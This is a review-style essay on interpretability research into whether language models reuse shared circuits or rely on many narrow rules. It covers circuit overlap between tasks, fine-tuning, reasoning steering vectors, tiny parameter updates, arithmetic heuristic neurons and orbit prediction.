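GPT-2 medium answered only 49.6 percent of the colour questions correctly. Its inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all three colours, so they suppressed the right answer as well as the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover to attend only to the two wrong colours, which raised accuracy to 93.7 percent and introduced no new mistakes.

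The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers used their knowledge of the wrong answers to direct the heads' attention. The negative mover lowers the score of any word it attends to, and redirecting that head alone brought accuracy to 78.1 percent. The effect on the mover heads is more informative. They attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the name circuit. The connection between inhibition heads and mover heads therefore works in this task, although the model normally doesn't use it well.

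Both tasks require the model to choose a word from the prompt and copy it, so the shared circuit fits the toolkit version. Merullo and colleagues also mention a task whose circuit in GPT-2 small has essentially no heads in common with the circuit for the name task. In this task, the model should continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. This lack of overlap counts against the single-mechanism version, though different researchers mapped the two circuits, and differences in method can make circuits look less alike than they are.

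### Digits, number words and months

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, looked for components shared between more obviously related tasks. They gave the model GPT-2 Small short lists of people, each born one month after the person before, and it had to supply the last person's month. If the third person was born in April, the answer was "May". Similar prompts used digits or number words instead of months. They measured how much higher the model scored the correct next item than the last item in the prompt's sequence. The table shows the percentage by which this margin shrank when they removed one head from the circuit.

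| Head removed | Digits | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, head 1 | 44 | 79 | 52 |
| Layer 4, head 4 | 33 | 34 | 73 |
| Layer 7, head 11 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| Layer 9, head 1 | 35 | 28 | 43 |

The head in layer 4 connects neighbouring items of a sequence, but only if they are in order. When a prompt contained months in order and digits out of order, the head connected the months but not the digits. The head in layer 7 passes information about the sequence to the last position, and the one in layer 9 attends to the most recent item. The step from "April" to "May" seems to happen mostly in layer 9's MLP, because the logit lens showed the right answer only after that MLP.

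Lan and colleagues found heads with similar roles in Llama 2 7B. They then removed the attention heads in each sequence circuit and tested the model on two-digit arithmetic. It failed on 92 to 100 percent of the prompts, compared with 33 percent of additions and 20 percent of subtractions when they removed random components instead. Removing the heads for continuing a list of months made the model fail all 50 additions.

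This suggests that the model uses some of the same components for arithmetic and calendar tasks, but the comparison makes the damage look more specific than it is. The random sets never included components common to all three sequence circuits. If the model needs some of those components for text of any kind, the random sets left them in place while the other ablations removed them. Testing the damaged model on ordinary prose would show how much of the effect is general damage. The shared heads may also do different jobs in different tasks, which Li and Subramani's results for individual neurons make more likely.

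### Entity tracking before and after fine-tuning

If fine-tuning improved a skill by building a new circuit, the old one should matter less afterwards. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, tested this on the base model Llama-7B and three models fine-tuned from it. Each prompt listed the object in each of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q", and the model then had to complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the".

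In the base model, the researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads that tracks the object's position in the text. One group of heads collects information about the earlier mention of the box. Two more groups find where the object was mentioned and pass that position to a last group, which retrieves the object. The researchers then kept the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model and replaced the output of every other head with its average. The table gives accuracy in percent.

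| Model | Further training | Whole model | Only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66 | 66 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67 | 65 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with small added weights | 82 | 73 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, changing all weights | 82 | 72 |

Random sets with the same number of heads scored at most 1 percent. The original heads therefore still accounted for most of the performance on the task after fine-tuning, and in the two arithmetic-trained models they performed it better than before. Prakash and colleagues also copied the output of the object-fetching heads from the arithmetic-trained models into Llama-7B as it processed the same prompt. This alone raised Llama-7B's accuracy to the level of the fine-tuned models, so the base model could use the copied representations without any adjustment.

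However, a new search in the arithmetic-trained models found a larger circuit of 175 heads, including nearly all of the original ones. The added heads had the same functions as the old ones, so the researchers describe fine-tuning as enhancing a mechanism. Because their circuits contain only attention heads and leave every MLP layer in place, this analysis could miss changes in the MLPs.

Training a model on arithmetic made it better at keeping track of boxes, which may be the most interesting result for the general-mechanism hypothesis. The two tasks have little subject matter in common, so they may share a component that arithmetic training improved. Ablating the 72 heads while the model does arithmetic would test this more directly.

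### An old representation with a new effect

Reasoning models write out long solutions before they answer, and often backtrack, dropping one approach and trying another. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the origin of backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. DeepSeek made this model by training Llama-3.1-8B on solutions written by a larger reasoning model.

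Ward and colleagues had the base model read the reasoning model's solutions. They averaged the base model's internal vectors from about 8 to 13 tokens before each change of approach, then subtracted its overall average vector. Adding the result to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. A vector computed from the reasoning model itself pointed in a similar direction and had about the same effect, but neither vector made the base model backtrack.

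The vector did not directly raise the score of "wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract, perhaps doubt about the current approach. The base model already had this representation, but only the reasoning model responded to it by backtracking. This fits the idea of a shared format, in which a new operation can use a value that an older computation produces, but it is not evidence that the base model contained a mechanism for backtracking.

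The researchers examined only one pair of models and describe their result as an existence proof. The vector was often strongly present when no backtracking followed, and was sometimes absent when the model did backtrack. Random noise also made the model write "wait" more often, but its effect was much smaller than the vector's.

### Steering a base model through a solution

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the gains from reasoning training without changing the base model's weights. They used nine pairs of base and reasoning models, ranging in size from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Four of the reasoning models were made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. Another four were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions, which is called distillation, and one had both kinds of training.

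The researchers used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences in each reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they trained a vector that makes the base model more likely to write sentences of that kind. They then had the base model write solutions while the reasoning model processed the same text. Whenever the two models predicted different next tokens, the researchers used the reasoning model's internal activity to choose a category and added that category's vector to the base model.

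The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and on MATH500, which is harder.

| Reasoning model | GSM8K: base | Steered | Reasoning | MATH500: base | Steered | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, 0.5 billion | 25.0 | 43.2 | 47.0 | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, 1.5 billion | 51.9 | 68.1 | 74.7 | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, 7 billion | 71.5 | 90.7 | 93.4 | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 |
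| Reinforcement learning, 32 billion | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 |
| Distillation, 32 billion | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 |

With a third problem set included, steering recovered an average of 76 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning, although it affected only about 5 to 12 percent of the tokens. For distilled models, Venhoff and colleagues report that it recovered 11 percent of the gain. The individual figures in their table average 8 percent, or 11 percent with the model that had both kinds of training. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already carry out, while distillation teaches new ones. But they acknowledge that their vectors may be worse at capturing what distillation adds.

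The base model relied heavily on a trained reasoning model, which checked every token and triggered steering where the base model was about to diverge. Control tests on two of the pairs show that both the choice of vectors and their timing mattered. The base models did worse with random vectors than with no steering. With the right kinds of vector at random positions, the smaller model lost all of its gain, while the larger one still closed 28 percent of the gap.

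Some of the gap may also come from how base models write their answers rather than from their mathematical ability. Base models often ramble or fail to give a clear final answer, and steering might partly correct that. The 32-billion-weight base model scored slightly lower than the 7-billion-weight one on both problem sets, which is odd if the scores measure mathematical ability.

### Thirteen trained parameters

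The usual way to fine-tune a model cheaply, called LoRA, leaves its weight matrices unchanged and trains a small correction to each. For a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, even the smallest corrections add up to about 2.5 million parameters, according to *How Low Can You Go* (2026). Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced this to a handful with a method they call TinyLoRA. To each weight matrix $W$ it adds the correction

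$$\Delta W = U\Sigma R V^{\top},\qquad R = v_1P_1 + \dots + v_uP_u$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the two directions in which $W$ already acts most strongly, and each $P_i$ is a fixed two-by-two matrix of random numbers. Training changes only the numbers $v_i$, which many weight matrices can share. The update can strengthen, weaken or mix each weight matrix's two strongest directions, but it can't add a new direction.

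Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K. Training only 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes, raised its accuracy from 76 to 91 percent, and training 120 raised it to 95 percent. Supervised training on written solutions reached only 83 percent with 13 parameters. They think this is because a written solution contains many details that don't matter, and supervised training doesn't separate them from the ones that do. In their reinforcement learning, the model tries each problem four times and the only feedback is whether each answer was right, which is at most four bits of information per problem.

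The 15-point gain depends heavily on how the untrained model is tested. In another experiment in the paper, which uses a baseline from other researchers, the same model scores 88.2 percent on GSM8K before training and 91.8 percent after training 13 parameters. A different test set-up can therefore change the untrained model's score by 12 points. The results on harder problems are more convincing. Average accuracy across six benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 50.1 percent with 13 trained parameters and to 53.2 percent with 196, compared with 55.2 percent when all 7.6 billion weights were trained.

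### What a tiny update can show

Twenty-six bytes (208 bits) are far too few to encode methods for solving algebra problems, so nearly everything the model needed for its better scores must already have been in its weights. But the model had already been instruction-tuned, so these results can't show that this ability came from next-token prediction. The reinforcement-learning pairs in Venhoff and colleagues' study are better evidence on that point because they start from base models.

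It's also unclear what kind of ability the model had before the update. The pretraining text of a modern model includes many worked solutions, and a model could have learned a separate template for each common type of problem. Morris and colleagues suggest that their update may mainly change the model's style, for instance by making it write longer answers. Longer answers would help whether the model had many templates or a general method of reasoning. The tiny update would then be much like a function vector, which selects a skill but isn't evidence of how general that skill is.

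Differences between model families suggest that the pretraining text matters. Llama models typically needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to perform as well, and they barely improved when fewer than five were trained. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have trained on similar problems, though the architectures also differ. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning also helped Qwen a lot and Llama only slightly. A general mechanism that any large body of text produces should depend less on the choice of model.

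Reinforcement learning may still add something new. In Venhoff and colleagues' experiments, the base model depended on the reasoning model for timing, and knowing when to check a result or change approach is itself an ability. In the two largest reinforcement-learning pairs, steering also left 40 to 50 percent of the gain on the harder problems unexplained. That remainder might reflect new skills, or only the crudeness of using at most 15 vectors. Letting the base model attempt each remaining problem thousands of times could help settle this. If it never solved problems that the reasoning model usually solves, it would be hard to argue that training had only taught the model when to use skills it already had.

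One could separate general ability from exposure to worked solutions by repeating the 13-parameter experiment on Levine and colleagues' base model talkie, which was trained on no program code, and on its twin, which was trained on web text. If using reinforcement learning to train a few hundred bytes of parameters made both models competent programmers, exposure could not be the explanation, but if only the twin improved, exposure probably would be.

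## Evidence for many narrow rules instead of a general mechanism

Training 13 parameters can bring out a model's mathematical ability, but that ability might rest on thousands of narrow rules instead of a general method. A rule can be vague or often wrong and still lower the training loss, as long as other rules make different mistakes. This is because every component of a transformer can raise or lower the scores of many tokens at once, and the prediction depends on the totals.

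Suppose 101 rules each pick the right one of two answers 60 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority answer is right about 98 percent of the time. Real rules would share some errors, so the gain would be smaller. But training could still reach good predictions by adding one mediocre rule after another, without any part of the network carrying out the whole task.

### Adding numbers by ranges and remainders

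In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a system of this kind in four language models that had no extra training in arithmetic. Their main example is Llama3-8B, which they gave prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300. The model treats each of these numbers as a single token, so it has to produce the whole answer at once instead of digit by digit.

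The researchers used activation patching to find the components that matter for arithmetic. Only a few attention heads matter, and three of them are used for all four operations. One copies the first number to the last position, another the operation sign, and the third the second number. MLP layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer. A linear probe could read the answer accurately only at the last position, from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

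An MLP layer consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the layer's input, multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the residual stream. For each arithmetic operation, the model needs only about 200 neurons, or 1.5 percent, in each of the later layers. Many of these neurons show a simple pattern when their activity is plotted for every pair of numbers. One neuron responds when a sum lies between about 240 and 270, and it most strongly raises the scores of the numbers from 250 to 259. Another responds to sums with a 6 in the tens place. A neuron in an earlier layer responds when one of the numbers being added leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5. It seems to supply this information to later neurons rather than raise the right answer's score directly. A sorting program matched 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation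 to at least one such pattern.

Take 187 + 67, which is 254. Three rules are enough to find the answer.

| Rule | Answers still possible |
|---|---|
| The sum is between 250 and 259 | 250, 251, 252 and so on up to 259 |
| Both numbers leave 2 after division by 5, so the sum leaves 4 | 254, 259 |
| Both numbers are odd, so the sum is even | 254 |

The real neurons add to candidates' scores instead of crossing candidates out. If each rule adds two points to every number it favours, 254 gets six points and no other number gets more than four. With so few rules, one failure could leave 254 and 259 tied, but with dozens of overlapping rules, the others would usually still give 254 the highest score.

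Nikankin and colleagues tested this account by removing all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on calculations that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, and it usually fell less on other calculations. The model still got many of the affected calculations right, partly because other rules also raised the scores of the same answers. Calculations the model got wrong had more applicable neurons, on average, than those it got right, but these neurons added slightly less in total to the right answer's score.

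The researchers also checked whether the rules had replaced a proper addition procedure from earlier in Pythia-6.9B's training, but found no such procedure. The rules accumulated gradually from the first checkpoint at which the model was good at arithmetic, and removing them ruined its accuracy at every stage tested.

These findings weaken the argument that compression favours a general procedure. There are 90,601 pairs of numbers from 0 to 300, so a few thousand neurons that each cover many sums are far more compact than a table with an entry for every pair. Partial rules can therefore compress arithmetic well, even if a procedure for carrying digits would be shorter still. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a model that splits numbers into single digits might learn such a procedure.

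### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how a trained network generalises when it learns something new, rather than looking for rules neuron by neuron, as researchers could in arithmetic. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it was.

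Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its star is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer to output this force, then had a program search for the formula that best described its outputs. For one sample of solar systems, the best formula was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times one of the masses. The search found a different formula for each of the five samples, and none was Newton's law. When the researchers gave a simple statistical method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search on its outputs found Newton's law all five times.

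Force is a slightly unfair target because it depends on the planet's mass. A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network could not have learned it from the orbits. Vafa and colleagues partly corrected for this by including two known forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the heavier one can be identified from the motion, but the law it produced was just as wrong.

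Their more general test, the inductive-bias probe, measures which generalisations a network prefers when its data allow several. In Othello, the same moves in a different order can lead to the same board. The researchers gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled examples, and recorded its guesses for other games. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If $\hat m_D(x)$ is the guess for game $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, and $\phi(x)$ is the board that the game leads to, the two scores are

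$$\text{R-IB}=P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB}=1-P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big)$$

R-IB is high if the network makes the same guess for games with the same board, and D-IB is high if it often makes different guesses for games with different boards. A good result requires both, because a network that always made the same guess would do perfectly on R-IB and fail on D-IB. After rescaling, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

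A transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB, while one with no earlier training scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning to predict moves had not taught the network to generalise based on the state of the board. It tended to treat boards alike if they allowed the same next moves, which is consistent with other researchers' finding that OthelloGPT represents the board unreliably. A version of the test on orbits that replaced labels with simple functions of the masses, positions and velocities also gave poor results.

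Other results in the same paper indicate that the network learned something reusable from pretraining. When the new task was to say which colour had more pieces on the board, the transformer trained on Othello reached 95.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75.4 percent for the untrained one. A random label, by contrast, has no connection with any feature of the board, so a network could represent the pieces fairly well and still generalise badly from such labels.

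Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the orbit result on how the coordinates were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. At the start of training, the network's representations of neighbouring positions were therefore no more similar than those of distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the token vectors in the trained network still gave only a rough map of space, which would make it hard to compute a distance, let alone a force.

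They then trained small transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to keep errors from building up. When a network could use only the last two positions, a linear probe recovered the force with an $R^2$ of 0.999 (1 is perfect). When it could use 100 positions, the probe recovered the force less precisely, with an $R^2$ of about 0.9, but recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse with an $R^2$ of 0.998. The network that could use 100 positions also made better predictions. It seems to have treated orbits as ellipses, as the astronomer Kepler did before Newton explained them.

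This complicates the case for narrow rules, because fitting an ellipse is a compact method that works for every such orbit. A network can lack Newton's law without holding a separate rule for each type of solar system. But Liu and colleagues' reply doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues, because it relied on probes alone and did not repeat the fine-tuning test. All the planets in the reply also orbited a star of the same mass, which makes the force easier to work out.

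Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's path with ten force values, without saying that they were forces, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor. These models certainly had Newton's law in their training text, so the test may measure whether they recognised an unlabelled quantity more than whether they could calculate it.

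### Answers that are too predictable

Researchers can also look for narrow rules by keeping a procedure fixed and varying how common the correct answer is. The steps for decoding a shift cipher, such as the Caesar cipher, are the same whether the message is a proverb or an unlikely sentence. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) found that the probability of the message affects how well language models decode it. GPT-4 sometimes replaced the real message with a well-known saying such as "We are what we repeatedly do." It also put words like "decryption" into messages that had nothing to do with ciphers, apparently because the instructions were about decoding.

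Wu and colleagues made the procedure unfamiliar by changing the rules, for example by using base 9 for addition. In the decoding task, the procedure is familiar and only the answer is unusual, so a model that could carry out the procedure should do equally well on common and unusual messages. However, a model with a general but noisy decoding method would also do worse on unusual messages. Suppose the decoded letters favor the true message over a certain proverb by 20 to one, but the proverb is 100 times as common in ordinary text. A good predictor would combine the two and prefer the proverb by five to one. The errors therefore show that the decoding was unreliable, either because the model used narrow rules or because it applied a general method imprecisely.

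*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports that models decode ciphers much better when they write out intermediate steps. But probability still affected the accuracy of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found that o1's accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47 percent for the least probable messages to 92 percent for the most probable. The study also tested Pig Latin, reversing lists of words, and swapping certain words with the ones before them. On all four tasks, o1 tended to write more tokens when the answer was improbable. It often did better than earlier models, especially on the swapping task. o1 is now two years old, so the effect may be much smaller in current models.

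### Separating memorised text from shared weights

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to separate narrow from general computation across a range of abilities. They used curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change slightly in a particular direction. If a model has memorised a passage, changing the weights that store it raises the loss steeply on that passage and hardly affects other text. Averaged over a lot of text, directions that store single passages therefore have lower curvature than directions that many inputs use. For example, a direction with a curvature of 1,000 for one passage in a million and zero for the rest has an average of 0.001, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every passage has an average of 1.

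The researchers estimated these averages for MLP layers in OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training text is public. For a weight matrix $W$, they found the main directions $v_j$ in the inputs and $u_i$ in the gradients at the output, and rewrote the matrix as

$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top},\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^{\top}Wv_j$$

The curvature of each part is approximately $\lambda_i\mu_j$, where $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ measure how strong the two directions are. In three late layers, the researchers kept the highest-curvature parts that together made up 60 percent of the total and set the others to zero. The table shows how much of its original accuracy the model kept.

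| Ability | Accuracy kept (percent) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95 to 106 |
| Answering from a supplied passage | 93 to 99 |
| Recalling facts without a passage | 74 to 86 |
| Mathematics | 66 to 74 |
| Reciting memorised text | 3 to 16 |

The edit also made ordinary prediction somewhat worse, raising perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8. Recall of common facts, such as a country's largest city, changed little, but accuracy in naming companies' chief executives fell by 78 percent.

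In one word problem, the damage to mathematics was limited to the final addition. The problem asks for the total number of sheep when Seattle has 20, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly found 80 and 160, but then gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. This error fits what Nikankin and colleagues found about arithmetic.

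Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and factual recall depend on specialised directions in the weights, while logical reasoning depends more on shared ones. They say a direction could also have low curvature because it belongs to a precise and sophisticated structure, and cite Kantamneni and Tegmark, who argue that language models add using trigonometry. A small disturbance might break a general procedure that needs exact values but not a rough method of choosing between a few answers.

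The abilities that survived the edit are also weaker evidence for general circuits than they seem. The edit left every attention head intact, and those heads can copy an answer from a supplied passage. In the researchers' example of improved logical reasoning, the edited model reached the right answer even though it evaluated "False or not True" as true, when it is false. Such mistakes can cancel out when a question has only two possible answers.

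### Rules that work beside general circuits

Even the arithmetic rules depend on general components. The heads that copy the two numbers and the sign to the last position do so for every pair of numbers. Operations also share more neurons than Nikankin and colleagues emphasise. On average, 54 percent of the neurons important for at least one of two operations were important for both. If each operation has 3,200 important neurons, about 2,240 of them, or 70 percent, are shared.

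A model can also use the same rules for several kinds of text. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found that models use a compact core of heuristic neurons across symbolic sums, program code and word problems, while less important neurons are more specific to one format. Such a rule covers a narrow set of numbers, but the model uses it fairly generally. It would therefore be a small reusable component, although the three formats are closely related, since each is a way of writing a sum.

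Arithmetic and language seem to share much less. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) found little evidence of a shared circuit, even with tasks chosen to bring out what the two have in common. This counts against the idea of a single mechanism, though according to the paper, circuits with little overlap may not be independent. The result also doesn't rule out sharing between other tasks. For example, a model could add by narrow rules, predict orbits badly from first principles, and still use the same heads to copy names and colours.

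Nikankin and colleagues found the same kind of rule-based system for arithmetic in Llama3-70B as in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and removing the relevant neurons did even more damage in the larger model. For arithmetic, then, the evidence so far doesn't support the argument that small models use narrow rules because they lack the capacity for a general mechanism. Larger models may still replace such rules on other tasks, or at sizes that nobody has examined in this way. Replacing them is less necessary for models that write out their steps. Long addition requires only adding single digits and keeping track of what to carry, so a model could follow a general procedure in its text and use narrow rules for each step.

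### When a set of rules becomes a mechanism

A set of narrow rules that covered every testable case would give the same answers as a general procedure. The difference between the two could also be partly a matter of description. For example, any whole number is determined by its last digit and a range of ten consecutive numbers that contains it. A network that systematically worked out both for a sum would have a real method of addition, although each of its neurons would look like a narrow rule.

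Researchers could help distinguish narrow rules from a general mechanism by measuring how many neurons a model needs to keep adding accurately as the numbers get larger. For pairs of numbers up to 1,000 instead of 100, a table of sums needs about 100 times as many entries. Rules for ranges of ten need about ten times as many neurons, rules for the last digit need no more, and a procedure for carrying digits only has to repeat the same step. The models would have to be trained on enough large sums, since otherwise a small neuron count might just mean that the model never learned them.

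Researchers could also change the computation in one place and see how far the change spreads. For example, they could fine-tune a model to give answers that are one too high, but only for sums between 100 and 150 written in digits. Other sums should stay correct if the model uses separate rules for each range, but the error should spread to larger sums, word problems and date calculations if one procedure produces them all. The fine-tuning would have to leave the later layers unchanged, because a model can also learn to add normally and then apply a shift, as Ye and colleagues found. The same training on a network with random weights would show how far the change spreads without a learned procedure to alter.
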